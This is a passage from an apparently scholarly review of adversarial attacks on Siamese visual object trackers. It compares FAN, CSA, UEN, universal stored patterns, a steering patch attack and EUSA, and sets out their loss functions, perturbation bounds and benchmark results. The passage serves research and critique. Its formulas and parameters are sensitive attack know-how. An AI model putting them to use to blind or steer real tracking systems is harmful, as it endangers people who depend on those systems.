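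The second component, the distance loss, is 1 divided by the distance between the two peaks, minus 0.7. Peaks two cells apart give a loss of −0.2 and peaks five cells apart give −0.5, so a more distant peak lowers the loss. It is unclear how much this term can contribute to training, because the position of a peak jumps from cell to cell. A slight change to the perturbation usually leaves the distance unchanged, so the gradient is usually zero. An implementation would have to smooth the positions somehow. The full drift loss is the distance loss plus ten times the score loss.

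Training on the ILSVRC 2015 videos took about three hours with one Titan XP graphics card. On OTB100, the attack on search regions lowered SiamFC's success score from 0.53 to 0.15 and its precision from 0.72 to 0.18, with an average SSIM of 0.93. On VOT2018, which restarts the tracker after each failure, failures rose from 48 to 246, while average overlap fell only from 0.49 to 0.42.

In relative terms, FAN did more damage on OTB100 than CSA, but it attacked an easier target. SiamFC uses the small AlexNet backbone, and SPARK had already done far more harm to an AlexNet tracker than to one with ResNet-50. FAN's comparison with PGD, a standard attack that takes repeated gradient steps, is also a poor guide to its relative strength. Liang and colleagues report that PGD reduced SiamFC's scores by only 3 per cent, but RTAA and SPARK also use gradient steps and nearly disabled comparable trackers.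 The PGD version used in the FAN comparison therefore probably had a poor objective.

### FAN's targeted attack

For a targeted attack, FAN drops the drift loss and uses what Liang and colleagues call an embedded feature loss:

L_embed = ‖φ(q + G(q)) − φ(e)‖

G(q) is the generator's perturbation for an image crop q, φ is the tracker's feature extractor, and e is a chosen image. The generator perturbs the template and the part of the search region where the attacker wants the box to go. It pushes the features of both towards those of e, so that the two match and the tracker mistakes that part of the search region for its target. Using another object as e made the perturbation too visible, so the attack uses Gaussian noise in place of the object's features.

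They tested this on a path that reverses the target's motion. If b(t) is the true box in frame t, the attacker's box is 2 × b(t−1) − b(t). Under attack, the tracker's centre was within 20 pixels of this path in 42 per cent of frames on OTB100. The formula makes this an easy path, though they call it the most difficult case. If the target moves from x = 100 to x = 104, the attacker's position is 96, only 8 pixels from the true one. The formula uses the true positions again in the next frame, so the gap does not accumulate. If a target moves less than 10 pixels a frame, the gap stays below 20 pixels, and a tracker that ignored the attack and followed the target perfectly would count as successfully steered.

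An unattacked SiamFC, whose precision on the true path is about 0.7, might therefore score higher on the attacker's path than the 0.42 that FAN achieved. The result is very little evidence of whether FAN can steer a tracker. A path that moves steadily away from the target would have tested this.

### Does FAN's loss work on trackers that regress boxes?

In *Universal, Transferable Adversarial Perturbations for Visual Object Trackers*, Nakka and Salzmann left FAN out of their comparisons. They explain in a footnote that its code is not public and that its authors did not reply to them. In their reimplementation, the distance loss worked only on trackers like SiamFC, not on those that regress boxes.

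A plausible reason is that SiamRPN++ can compensate for a shifted peak. In SiamFC, a peak two cells to the left moves the box to the left. In SiamRPN++, each position has its own offsets, which the tracker learned so that it could place a box on the target from nearby positions too. A peak two cells, or 16 pixels, to the left may have an offset of 16 pixels to the right, which puts the box back on the target. Liang and colleagues suggest something similar, writing that SiamRPN++'s architecture can correct some spatial offsets.

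The claim is still weak evidence, because the footnote gives no scores and a reimplementation can fail for reasons unrelated to the original, particularly when the printed formulas leave so much unspecified. Nakka and Salzmann's own attack also raises the score of a displaced box, and it works well on SiamRPN++. If FAN's loss does fail on that tracker, the cause is probably the details of the loss rather than the idea of a displaced peak.

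### Whether a generator needs a discriminator

CSA and FAN also differ in how they keep the perturbation faint. FAN follows AdvGAN in training a discriminator network alongside the generator. The discriminator processes overlapping patches of an image and learns to output 1 for clean images and 0 for perturbed ones. The generator's loss falls when the discriminator outputs 1 for a perturbed image. FAN also penalizes the size of the perturbation directly, much like CSA's L2 term.

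Yan and colleagues considered adding a discriminator but left it out. The L2 penalty already limits the perturbation and is easy to optimise. A discriminator has to improve in step with the generator, which is difficult when the generator is also learning to lower the target's scores and shrink the predicted boxes. If the discriminator improves too quickly, training may favour passing its test over attacking the tracker.

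The CSA paper says that numerous experiments support leaving out a discriminator, but it reports no scores for a version of CSA with one. FAN has no version without one. Comparing the two attacks doesn't show whether a discriminator helps, because CSA's average change of 0.98 and FAN's SSIM of 0.93 measure different things on different trackers.

The best evidence that a generator can work without a discriminator is *A Unified Multi-Scenario Attacking Network for Visual Object Tracking* (2021), by Chen, Fu and colleagues. Chen, the first author, had previously thought trained attacks impossible. They trained a generator called UEN against a frozen tracker, with no discriminator or L2 penalty, and clipped its output to a perturbation bound of 16. UEN lowered SiamRPN++'s success score on OTB100 from 0.696 to 0.089, compared with 0.349 for CSA.

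UEN's loss combines the aims of CSA and FAN by training the generator to lower the scores of boxes at the centre and raise those of the five boxes farthest from the target, in the corners of the map. The window favours the centre over the corners. With the constants of OpenMMLab's SiamRPN++, and ignoring the penalty on size, a corner box must outscore the central one by 0.42/0.58 = 0.72 before the tracker chooses it, so the generator has to push both scores almost to their limits.

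It is uncertain how much of the gain over CSA comes from this loss, because UEN was also allowed a much stronger perturbation. UEN can change every pixel value by up to 16, while CSA's L2 penalty held the average change in the example image to about 1. Neither group tested its loss under the other's limit.

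## 2020 to 2022: from one generated pattern per video to one pattern for every video

CSA and FAN degrade tracking most when they run a generator on every frame. In December 2020, Krishna Kanth Nakka and Mathieu Salzmann, of the Swiss university EPFL, published a preprint on an attack that runs its generator only once per video. They later found that the trained generator outputs almost the same pattern for every video. An attacker can therefore run it once, store the pattern and add it to any video.

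### One pattern from the template

The generator takes only the template as input and outputs one pattern, which the attacker adds to every search region for the rest of the video. CSA's template attack also runs once per video, but it adds its output to the template. Nakka and Salzmann report that generating their pattern takes 8 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics card. CSA takes about that long for each search region, or 4.7 seconds in total for an average OTB100 video.

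The generator was trained on GOT-10k videos to attack SiamRPN++ with the ResNet-50 backbone. In each training step, it produces one pattern from a template, and that pattern is added to several search regions from later in the same video. A pattern that works on only some of these frames gets a higher loss, so training favours patterns that work on all of them. As in CSA's training, each search region is centred on the target's true box.

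The loss has three parts:

L = L_fool + L_shift + L_p

The fooling loss, L_fool, reuses CSA's cooling and shrinking losses, with the same weights, to lower the target's score and shrink its box.

The shift loss is new. It picks one false box, t, and trains the pattern to make the tracker choose it:

L_shift = 0.1 × (−log H(t)) + 1 × |R(t) − r*|

Here H(t) is the probability that the attacked tracker gives the false box. The first term falls as this probability rises, with −log H(t) dropping from 4.6 at a probability of 0.01 to 0.1 at 0.9. The second term sums the differences between the tracker's four regression values at t and the values r* that would give exactly the intended box. It addresses a suspected weakness in FAN's loss, which moves the peak of the classification map but doesn't constrain the regression map, so the regression values could still put the box back on the target.

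In the untargeted attack, the false box measures 64 by 64 pixels and lies four grid cells, or 32 pixels, directly below the centre of the search region. The standard crop enlarges a 50-pixel square target to 50 × 255/201 = 63 pixels and scales any other square target to the same size. The false box is therefore about as large as an ordinary target, so the tracker's penalty on size changes has little effect on it. For a 50-pixel target, the 32-pixel offset corresponds to 25 pixels in the original frame. If the target stands still and the tracker picks the false box twice in a row, the predicted box no longer overlaps the target.

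The perceptibility loss, L_p, keeps the pattern faint:

L_p = 500 × ‖S − Clip(S + δ)‖²

Here S is the clean search region, δ is the generator's output, and Clip limits every change to the perturbation bound. In his doctoral thesis, *Understanding Deep Neural Networks using Adversarial Attacks*, Nakka (2022) explains that the attack clips the output before adding it to the search region. With a bound of 8, a raw output of +12 becomes +8. The loss penalises even changes within the bound, which encourages the generator to leave pixels unchanged where a change does not help.

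### What the false box adds

The full attack lowered SiamRPN++'s success score on OTB100 from 0.69 to 0.149 with a bound of 8, and to 0.070 with a bound of 16. In the same experiments, CSA's strongest version, which perturbs the template and every search region, lowered the score to 0.331 with a bound of 8. The older SiamRPN's score fell from 0.651 to 0.208 when the generator was trained against that tracker.

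Most of the advantage over CSA comes from the shift loss. The table shows the results when Nakka and Salzmann trained with only some of the loss terms, again with a bound of 8.

| Terms used in training | OTB100 success | VOT2018 EAO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| no attack | 0.695 | 0.340 |
| fooling loss (lower the target's score and shrink its box) | 0.387 | 0.095 |
| shift loss (raise the false box's score and fix its position) | 0.405 | 0.063 |
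| raise the false box's score only | 0.501 | 0.094 |
| lower the target's score and raise the false box's score | 0.191 | 0.024 |
| all terms | 0.149 | 0.017 |

The fooling loss and the shift loss do similar damage alone and far more together, which is consistent with how a tracker chooses its box. If an attack only lowers the target's score, the window can still keep the box near the centre, where the target is. If it only raises the score of a false box, the target's score may still be higher. The two terms that act on scores cause most of the damage, and adding the two that act on box geometry lowers the success score only from 0.191 to 0.149. SiamRPN++'s ability to correct a shifted peak is therefore a minor obstacle, at least when the peak moves four cells.

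In the same experiment, training only the false box's position and size left success on OTB100 at 0.654. The reported EAO on VOT2018 was 0.024, among the lowest, which looks like an error.

The false box's distance from the centre matters less than one might expect. The window values below come from the Hanning formula, though Nakka and Salzmann describe the tracker's window as a Gaussian, which has a similar shape.

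| Distance in cells | Window value at the false box | OTB100 success | VOT2018 restarts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no false box | – | 0.387 | 330 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.166 | 1,180 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.149 | 1,524 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.138 | 1,552 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.157 | 1,563 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.226 | 1,189 |

A false box farther from the centre moves the tracker more, but the window also lowers its score more. With OpenMMLab's window weight of 0.42, a false box four cells from the centre with a perfect score before windowing beats a target at the centre that scores below 0.82. At ten cells, the target has to score below about 0.32. Nakka and Salzmann also attribute the weaker attack at ten cells to the window.

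The false box matters even more against trackers built for long videos. The long-term version of SiamRPN++ switches to a search region of 850 by 850 pixels when its confidence drops below 0.8. An attack that only lowers the target's score triggers this wider search and gives the tracker a chance to find the target again. On the long videos of VOT2018-LT, with a bound of 16, patterns trained without the shift loss lowered the tracker's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.61 to 0.50, while patterns trained with the shift loss lowered it to 0.08. The tracker also kept its normal speed under the full attack, which suggests it rarely widened its search.

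On VOT2018, the full attack raised the number of restarts from 69 to 1,524. The clean EAO of 0.340 is well below the 0.414 in SiamRPN++'s own paper, so the baseline is doubtful, but the attack's effect is many times larger than that discrepancy. The reported failure rates imply that the benchmark has about 21,400 frames, so the attacked tracker failed once every 14 frames. Under OpenMMLab's rules, the tracker restarts five frames after a failure, so it typically held its target for about nine frames.

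These restarts also gave early but weak evidence that the template might not matter much. After each failure, the tracker receives a new template, but the attack kept using the pattern made from the first one. The evidence was weak because all the templates in a video show the same object.

### The same pattern whatever the template

In the universal version, Nakka and Salzmann report that the trained generator produces a fixed pattern "irrespective of the input template". To test this, they fed it the template from the first video of OTB100, stored the output and added it to every video in their benchmarks. They compared this with making a new pattern from each video's own template. They attacked a SiamRPN++ tracker with MobileNet, a small backbone designed for phones, and used a perturbation bound of 8.

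| Benchmark and measure | No attack | Pattern made for each video | One stored pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OTB100 success | 0.657 | 0.217 | 0.212 |
| OTB100 precision | 0.862 | 0.281 | 0.272 |
| LaSOT success | 0.450 | 0.114 | 0.111 |
| VOT2018 EAO | 0.400 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| VOT2018 restarts | 51 | 1,088 | 1,037 |

The stored pattern was as strong as the video-specific ones, and very slightly stronger on OTB100 and LaSOT. The gap was similarly small on the drone videos of UAV123 and on four other trackers. This is the clearest evidence against the early doubts about universal perturbations, because the stored pattern came from one object yet worked on videos of many others, and the generator had not trained on the objects in the test videos.

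All these figures are for transfer attacks, since Nakka and Salzmann trained the generator on the ResNet-50 version and attacked the MobileNet one. They give no score for the stored pattern on the ResNet-50 version, where a video-specific pattern reached 0.149. Video-specific patterns might have an advantage there that disappears in transfer, but it is unlikely to be large if the outputs really are nearly identical.

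The evidence that the patterns are nearly identical is mostly indirect. The paper compares benchmark scores rather than measuring the difference between the patterns, and two patterns could look different and still do equal damage. The paper also tests only one stored pattern.

Results were less consistent for the generator trained without the shift loss. On OTB100, its video-specific patterns lowered success to 0.347 and its stored pattern only to 0.408. On VOT2018 the stored pattern did better, causing 448 restarts against 347 for the video-specific patterns, and on LaSOT it was also slightly better. So the template seems to affect this generator's output more, but not in a way that reliably helps the attack. This may be because the fooling loss involves the target itself, whose appearance varies, while the shift loss uses a false box of the same size and in the same place for every video.

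The stored pattern's strength also depends on how training weights each term. On the MobileNet tracker, the published weights gave a result of 0.212, where lower means a stronger attack. A tenfold increase in the weight on the false box's score raised this to 0.471, and the same increase for its position raised it to 0.421. For the term that shrinks the target's box, the increase lowered the result to 0.162, so the published setting is not the strongest for this tracker. A distance of four cells gave the strongest attack here, with a precision of 0.272, compared with 0.332 at two cells and 0.427 at ten.

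It is hard to accept Nakka and Salzmann's claim to be the first to show that universal perturbations exist for visual tracking. Their 2020 preprint describes one pattern per video, and Li and colleagues reported patterns that work across videos and trackers in May 2021, more than a year before their universal version appeared at a workshop of the vision conference ECCV. The abstract of *Efficient Universal Shuffle Attack for Visual Object Tracking* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) makes the same oversight by describing all previous attacks as video-specific.

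### Why one pattern can be enough

Nakka and Salzmann attribute the fixed output to the generator's limited input. The generator does not receive the search region, so it cannot adapt the pattern to the surroundings and has to learn one that disrupts a Siamese network's object features in general. This explains why the pattern does not depend on the background, but does not fully explain why it does not depend on the object, which the generator does receive.

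The way a tracker crops its input may supply the missing part of the explanation, though this is an inference from the tracker's design that they did not test. In an ordinary photograph, an object can be anywhere and any size. In a search region, the target is near the centre as long as tracking is going well, and its size varies much less because the crop rescales it. A square target is about 64 pixels wide in the search region whether it was 20 or 200 pixels wide in the frame. Shape still has some effect, so a target of 100 by 25 pixels becomes about 107 by 27. A pattern added to the search region therefore always falls in about the same place relative to the target. It can suppress the tracker's response in the middle and create a stronger response just below, whatever the target is. The dependence on the template that Guo and colleagues pointed to would then matter little in an untargeted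 attack.

Once the attack begins to work, the target is no longer centred. The pattern was not trained for this, because the training crops contain no badly misplaced targets, but the window now helps the attacker. If a 50-pixel target stands still and the tracker picks the false box three times, the target is twelve cells from the centre of the grid, where the window has fallen to 0. The pattern therefore mainly has to beat a centred target in the first few frames.

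The published patterns broadly fit this explanation. In the universal paper's main illustration, the generator trained with the shift loss places an object-like patch at the position of the false box, while CSA's perturbation is concentrated at the centre, where it lowers the target's score. The captions of two further figures, however, describe the patterns as concentrated around the centre both with and without the shift loss. This can be consistent with the main illustration, because the false box is 64 pixels high and its centre is 32 pixels below the crop's centre, so its top edge runs through the middle of the crop. But the phrase "around the center region" is loose enough to fit many other patterns as well.

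Patterns made for targeted attacks are better evidence, because where they are strongest changes with the intended direction. They concentrate around the box that the attacker wants the tracker to choose, and the tracker tends to move that way, so the pattern's position within the crop does seem to control where the box goes. The universal paper doesn't report a direct test of this, which would be to move the stored pattern a few cells within the search region, or enlarge it, and see whether the tracker's error changes accordingly.

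Centred crops probably make a tracker easier to attack than the early doubts suggested, but they cannot fully explain why universal patterns work. SiamFC also centres its search region on its last prediction, yet the preprint's patterns, trained on SiamRPN++, lowered its success score on OTB100 only from 0.569 to 0.559. The pattern must also produce features that the victim's network identifies as a target, and the features that work on SiamRPN++ evidently do not work on SiamFC. Centred crops are also not strictly necessary, since Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found universal patterns for photographs without them.

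### Steering with twelve stored patterns

Because one fixed pattern cannot steer the tracker along a path that turns, Nakka and Salzmann store twelve patterns and switch between them. They give the generator a second input, a mask that is 1 inside the box the attacker wants and 0 elsewhere, and train the generator with the shift loss aimed at that box. During training, they randomly vary the box's position around the centre.

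After training, they choose twelve points on a circle four or five cells from the centre of the grid and generate one pattern for each. All twelve patterns are generated from a single template, again from the first video of OTB100. In each frame, the attack computes the direction the tracker must move to reach the chosen path, then adds the stored pattern closest to that direction. If the points are evenly spaced, neighbouring patterns are 30 degrees apart, so the closest is at most 15 degrees from the required direction.

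They tested two kinds of path. The first moves 3 pixels horizontally and 3 vertically in every frame, along one of the four diagonals. The second follows the target's true path at a constant offset of 80 pixels in each direction. The score, measured with a perturbation bound of 16, is the share of frames in which the predicted centre is within 20 pixels of the chosen path. The table compares the results of the stored patterns on the MobileNet tracker with those of the preprint, where Nakka and Salzmann made twelve new patterns for each video and attacked the ResNet-50 tracker directly.

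| Path | Benchmark | Patterns made for each video, ResNet-50 | Twelve stored patterns, MobileNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| constant direction | OTB100 | 0.537 | 0.521 |
| constant direction | VOT2018 | 0.692 | 0.745 |
| constant offset | OTB100 | 0.456 | 0.544 |
| constant offset | VOT2018 | 0.562 | 0.515 |

The stored patterns did about as well as the video-specific ones, even though they had to transfer to another backbone, which is harder. Across four benchmarks, they kept the MobileNet tracker near the chosen path in 62.7 per cent of frames for constant directions and 48.7 per cent for constant offsets.

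These paths are a much better test than FAN's reversed motion, which a tracker could match by ignoring the attack. The offset path runs 113 pixels from the target, so a tracker that follows the target perfectly scores 0. When the path moves in a constant direction, a tracker that stays on a motionless target is within 20 pixels of the path for only the first four frames.

The scores for constant directions may still be too high on long videos. Over the 915 frames of an average UAV123 video, the path would move 2,745 pixels sideways, more than the width of a high-definition image. The papers do not explain what happens when the path reaches the edge. If it stops there, a tracker stuck in a corner would count as successfully steered for the rest of the video. That might be why the highest score, 0.768, comes from LaSOT, which has very long videos. The offset path is less affected by this problem,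 and it scored 0.489 on LaSOT.

To make the tracker follow a path offset from the target, an attacker must know the target's true position in every frame. Nakka and Salzmann took these positions from the benchmark's annotations. In a live video, the attacker would need to get them from a second tracker that the perturbation does not mislead. Pushing the tracker in a constant direction requires only its last predicted box, which the attacker must know anyway to place the pattern.

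The stored patterns also let the attacker choose the direction of each step but not its length. A pattern trained to move the box four cells moves it 25 pixels for a 50-pixel target, but the diagonal path advances only about 4 pixels per frame, so the box would overshoot and have to come back. One overshoot can exceed the 20-pixel limit, which may explain some of the frames in which steering failed. Patterns for several step lengths could reduce the error but would enlarge the stored set.

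The reason twelve patterns worked best is less clear. For offset paths on OTB100, four patterns gave a precision of 0.273, eight gave 0.308, twelve gave 0.544 and 23 gave 0.393. Nakka and Salzmann say the result levels off or declines marginally beyond twelve, but the MobileNet tracker's precision fell by more than a quarter between twelve and 23. Finer spacing cannot explain both the rise at twelve and the fall at 23. Going from eight patterns to twelve reduces the largest error in direction only from 22.5 to 15 degrees, and going to 23 reduces it to about 8. Some patterns may steer better than others, in which case the 0.544 is partly due to a lucky set of twelve.

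## 2021 to 2022: universal perturbations optimised directly, without a generator

Nakka and Salzmann got their stored pattern from a network whose output hardly depended on its input. An attacker can also skip training a network and adjust the pattern's pixel values directly by gradient steps over many videos, much as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had done with photographs. For one search region, this means optimising about 195,000 values. Li and colleagues used this method in 2021 for an attack that steers the tracker along a chosen path. In 2022, Liu and colleagues used it for the Efficient Universal Shuffle Attack (EUSA), which is designed only to make the tracker lose its target.

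### A false target and a template to match it

The attack on SiamFC++ by Li and colleagues uses two patterns trained together. The attacker adds the first, δ, across the template once, when tracking starts. The second, p, is a small translucent patch that the attacker adds to the search region in every later frame, where the attacker wants the tracker's box to go. The patch acts as a false target, and δ alters the template so that the patch matches it.

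Training requires labels for the wrong answer. SiamFC++ outputs a classification map, a regression map and a third map, called quality, which estimates how close each position is to the target's centre. The tracker uses quality to lower the scores of positions near the target's edge. Normally the labels for all three maps come from the true box. For the attack they come from the box of the false target:

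- The classification label is 1 at positions inside the false box and 0 everywhere else, including on the real target.
- The regression label holds the distances l, t, r and b from a position to the left, top, right and bottom sides of the false box.
- The quality label is √(min(l, r)/max(l, r) × min(t, b)/max(t, b)).

If the false box is 64 pixels square, a position 8 pixels to the left of its centre has l = 24, r = 40 and t = b = 32. Its quality label is √(24/40) = 0.77, compared with 1 at the centre.

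The attack then minimises

L = L_cls + L_quality + L_reg + penalty(δ) + penalty(p)

The first three terms measure how far the tracker's outputs are from the false labels when it receives the altered template and a search region containing the patch. The penalties grow with the L2 size of each pattern, and every term has its own weight. Each training step updates both patterns:

δ ← δ − 0.1 × sign(∂L/∂δ)

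p ← p − 0.1 × sign(∂L/∂p)

Because the update uses only the gradient's sign, every pixel value moves by 0.1 per step. A value that moves in the same direction for 160 steps changes by 16, and it isn't clipped there. Only the penalty limits the change, so pixel values that strongly affect the tracker can go well past the usual bounds.

The training images come from COCO, a dataset of still photographs, and from the training portions of the video datasets ILSVRC-VID, GOT-10k and LaSOT. Li and colleagues kept the training images separate from the test videos. They released their code with the journal version, so other groups can check this attack more easily than they can check FAN.

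### Following the chosen path

On the GOT-10k validation videos, SiamFC++ normally has an average overlap of 0.760 with the real target. Under attack, that overlap fell to 0.153, while the overlap with the chosen path was 0.840. The tracker therefore followed the false target more accurately than it normally follows real ones, which is plausible because the patch never turns, changes shape or disappears behind another object.

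These two scores also rule out the flaw in FAN's reversed-motion test. One minus the overlap is a distance between boxes that obeys the triangle inequality, so the real and false boxes must be at least (1 − 0.153) − (1 − 0.840) = 0.687 apart on average. Their average overlap is therefore at most 0.313, and a tracker that ignored the attack and followed the real target perfectly could score no higher than that on the chosen path.

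Nakka and Salzmann's twelve stored patterns let the attacker choose the direction of a step but not its length. With a patch, the attacker can choose both, because the same pattern can go anywhere in the search region. The tracker then centres its next search region on the patch, so its path can move away from the real target.

An offset path again requires the target's position in every frame. However, the method does not need the true boxes after training, and Li and colleagues also ran the attack without them.

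### Why both patterns are necessary

The table shows how well SiamFC++ followed the real target when the attack used only one of its two patterns.

| Pattern used | Average overlap with the real target |
| --- | --- |
| none | 0.760 |
| patch in the search region only | 0.714 |
| template pattern only | 0.510 |
| both | 0.153 |

The patch alone lowers the tracker's score by 0.046 and the template pattern alone by 0.250. Together they lower it by 0.607, about twice the sum of the separate losses. The patch has little effect alone because the clean template still describes the real object, and a fixed patch cannot resemble every object that might be tracked. The template pattern alone gives the tracker a poor description of its target, but the real object is often still the best match available.

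This also addresses Guo and colleagues' objection that the template differs from video to video, because the attacker changes every template in the same way so that very different objects all match the same patch. FAN's targeted attack used a similar idea but had to run a generator.

The ablation does not necessarily contradict Yan and colleagues, who found that changing the template harmed SiamRPN++ less than changing the search regions. Their perturbation falls mainly on the target and can lower its score directly, while the patch is placed where the attacker wants the box to go and changes the real target's pixels only if it overlaps the target.

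Chen and colleagues, in their paper on UEN, objected that an attack on the first frame alone cannot affect a tracker that is already running. This attack has the same limitation, since the patch does little without the altered template. An attacker who arrives late would have to wait until someone restarts the tracker.

### Visibility as the price

As training goes on, the patterns become more visible, and SSIM falls to 0.79 for the template and 0.56 in the patch area. FAN's perturbed images had an average SSIM of 0.93, although on a different tracker. Li and colleagues call the template perturbation imperceptible in their abstract, which is hard to reconcile with an SSIM of 0.79.

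The patch is probably easier to notice than the template pattern, because it appears in every frame as a faint shape moving beside the real target. The template pattern affects only a single crop from the first frame, which a person watching live video sees for about 33 milliseconds, if at all.

Averaging SSIM over the whole search region would hide the patch's low score of 0.56. If the patch covers a twentieth of the region and the rest is unchanged, the average is about 1 − 0.05 × (1 − 0.56) = 0.98, which looks excellent. Measuring the patch area separately, as they did, shows the distortion more accurately, but it makes the figure look worse than those in papers that average over the whole image.

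To make the patch harder to see, Li and colleagues tried a variant based on YCbCr, a colour format that separates brightness from colour. People notice small changes in colour less than changes in brightness. The variant made the patch less visible but weakened the attack. The variant's SSIM values are uncertain because the headings of the template and patch columns appear to be swapped, judging by the rest of the paper.

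Steering only partly explains why the moving patch is visible. Their baseline pattern, which covers the whole search region and cannot steer the tracker, was about as translucent. Only a penalty limits the magnitude of either perturbation. Nakka and Salzmann's stored pattern severely degraded tracking with a bound of 8, so an attacker who only wants the tracker to fail may not need such visible changes. Nobody has reported how well the moving patch works under a bound of 8 or 16.

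### EUSA's three losses

EUSA returns to a single pattern over the whole search region, with a bound of 16. Liu and colleagues define a "triple loss", which the attack maximises:

L = L_f + 0.9 × L_c + 0.7 × L_d

The feature loss, L_f, compares the tracker's features for the clean and perturbed search regions channel by channel. It increases as their cosine similarity falls, but stops increasing once the similarity is below a set margin.

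The confidence loss, L_c, lowers the scores of all candidate boxes. The tracker's formula suggests that this does not overcome the window, although Liu and colleagues present it as a way to do so. If every candidate scores 0.1 and has the same size penalty, the window alone determines the choice, and the tracker picks the centre. The box then stays where it is until the target moves away.

The drift loss, L_d, acts on the regression map. One part pushes boxes in a given direction, and the other drives the regression values for width and height towards 0, which Liu and colleagues call a shrinking attack. In SiamRPN++, however, a value of 0 leaves the anchor at its original size. As printed, this part of the loss would pull the box towards the anchor's shape and would shrink it only if the target were larger than the anchor.

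The last two losses should complement each other. When all scores are low, the tracker chooses the central candidate, and the drift loss then controls where that candidate's box goes. The ablation on SiamRPN++ with ResNet-50 does not include this pair:

| Losses used | OTB2015 success | OTB2015 precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| no attack | 0.696 | 0.905 |
| feature | 0.400 | 0.594 |
| confidence | 0.384 | 0.541 |
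| drift | 0.390 | 0.546 |
| feature and confidence | 0.371 | 0.512 |
| feature and drift | 0.362 | 0.500 |
| all three | 0.236 | 0.327 |

Adding the feature loss to either the confidence loss or the drift loss lowers success by less than 3 points. Using all three lowers it by at least 12 points more. Most of that further drop may therefore come from combining the confidence and drift losses, and an attack without the feature loss might do nearly as well.

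### Choosing the videos and shuffling them

EUSA computes its pattern from part of a video collection. It computes the gradient of the triple loss on each video's template and first search region, then keeps the videos with the largest gradients. Liu and colleagues reason that these videos are sensitive to attack. At the same sampling rate, this selection method beat random selection by at least 5.8 points of precision and 2.3 points of success.

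The attack then builds 50 candidate patterns. Each starts at zero and goes once through the selected videos in a different random order. For each video, EUSA picks one random frame and updates the pattern:

δ ← clip(δ + 0.9 × sign(∂L/∂δ), −16, 16)

At the end, the method keeps the candidate with the highest total loss over its pass. That total includes the early steps, when the pattern was still weak, and each candidate's pass used different random frames. The winner may have scored highest partly because its frames were easy. Comparing the 50 finished patterns on the same frames would be fairer. Liu and colleagues report no result for a single candidate, so it is unclear how much the shuffling contributes.

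The step size also limits how strong the pattern can be. With one step of 0.9 per video, a pattern computed from ten videos can change a pixel value by at most 9, and reaching the bound of 16 takes at least 18 videos. Experiments that vary the number of videos therefore also vary the strength of the pattern.

### EUSA against the one-shot attack

Liu and colleagues compared EUSA with the one-shot template attack of Chen and colleagues, which has the same bound. EUSA computed a separate pattern for each tracker.

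| Tracker | OTB2015 success: clean | one-shot | EUSA | VOT2018 EAO: clean | one-shot | EUSA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SiamRPN | 0.668 | 0.204 | 0.202 | 0.338 | 0.082 | 0.055 |
| SiamRPN++ (ResNet-50) | 0.696 | 0.262 | 0.236 | 0.413 | 0.115 | 0.072 |
| SiamRPN++ (MobileNet) | 0.658 | 0.261 | 0.183 | 0.411 | 0.101 | 0.056 |
| SiamMask | 0.647 | 0.481 | 0.225 | 0.406 | 0.165 | 0.043 |

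On OTB2015, EUSA performs about the same as the one-shot attack against SiamRPN and much better against SiamMask. Its advantage against SiamRPN++ with ResNet-50 is smaller than it appears in the table, because Chen and colleagues reported 0.252 for their own one-shot attack on that tracker. For the other three trackers, the one-shot scores are the same in both papers.

It is notable that EUSA's universal pattern matches the one-shot attack, which is optimised for each video, but the two attacks perturb different inputs. The one-shot attack alters one template per video, while EUSA alters every search region, and other experiments have found that perturbing the search region is more effective. Isolating the effect of universality would require testing a universal and a per-video perturbation on the same input.

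The EUSA paper also does not report a test with random noise. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, random noise with a bound of 10 considerably harmed tracking on VOT2018, so a bound of 16 probably does some harm whatever the pattern. EUSA's much lower scores cannot come from noise alone, but its optimised pattern accounts for less than the full drop from the clean score.

Direct optimisation also has no clear advantage over a pattern taken from a generator. On SiamRPN++ with MobileNet, EUSA did somewhat better than Nakka and Salzmann's stored pattern on OTB and worse on VOT2018, even though EUSA's perturbation bound was twice as large and it had white-box access to this tracker. EUSA's pattern receives far less training, and its loss doesn't pull the tracker towards a false box.

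### What a restart tests

A template attack has a weakness on VOT2018, because each restart gives the tracker a new, clean template without the perturbation. Computing another perturbation takes up to 100 gradient steps. A pattern added to the search regions is still there after the restart. Liu and colleagues conclude that the one-shot attack fails on the frames that follow a template change.

Their own failure rates do not quite fit this account. If these rates are failures per 100 frames, then over VOT2018's roughly 21,400 frames SiamRPN++ with ResNet-50 failed about 52 times without an attack, 248 times under the one-shot attack and 439 times under EUSA. The one-shot attack therefore caused nearly 200 extra failures, but it could have caused only about 60, one per video, if its perturbation had affected only the first template of each video.

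Liu and colleagues most likely added each video's first perturbation to its later templates as well, though the paper does not describe this. If so, the comparison would show that a perturbation made for one template still works on a new template of the same object, but less well. Chen and colleagues did not test their attack on VOT, so there is no original result to check against.

EUSA's result is still informative because the tracker failed about seven times per video under the same pattern, even though each restart gave it a fresh template. Average overlap during tracking also fell, from 0.602 to 0.461. *Handcrafted and Deep Trackers* (2018) explains that the VOT toolkit leaves out the ten frames after each restart, so the fresh starts did not inflate this figure much.

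Liu and colleagues attribute this resistance to restarts to the random shuffling. A simpler explanation is that EUSA draws the template and the search region from different frames during training and never fits the pattern to a single template. The paper's formula adds the pattern only to search regions, but on their conference poster it goes into "the template and search frames", so its placement is not entirely clear. If the attack also needs the pattern in the template, the attacker has to add it again after every restart. That would take little computation with a stored pattern, as it would for the template pattern of Li and colleagues.

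Restarts test universality only partially, because the object stays the same. They also make attacks harder to compare, because an early failure changes where the tracker starts next. The VOT challenge later dropped restarts for this reason. According to *Multi-modal Visual Tracking* (2020), the 2020 edition for colour and thermal video used fixed starting points instead, so that the first failure no longer influenced later ones.

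### Where EUSA's training videos came from

A pattern is universal only if it works on videos that were not used to make it. Liu and colleagues don't mention a training set separate from OTB2015 and VOT2018. They write that a sampling rate of 0.1 on OTB2015 means "only 10 frames". EUSA uses one frame per video, so the full collection must have had 100 videos, which is the size of OTB2015. It therefore seems very likely that they computed the pattern on videos from the benchmark they tested it on.

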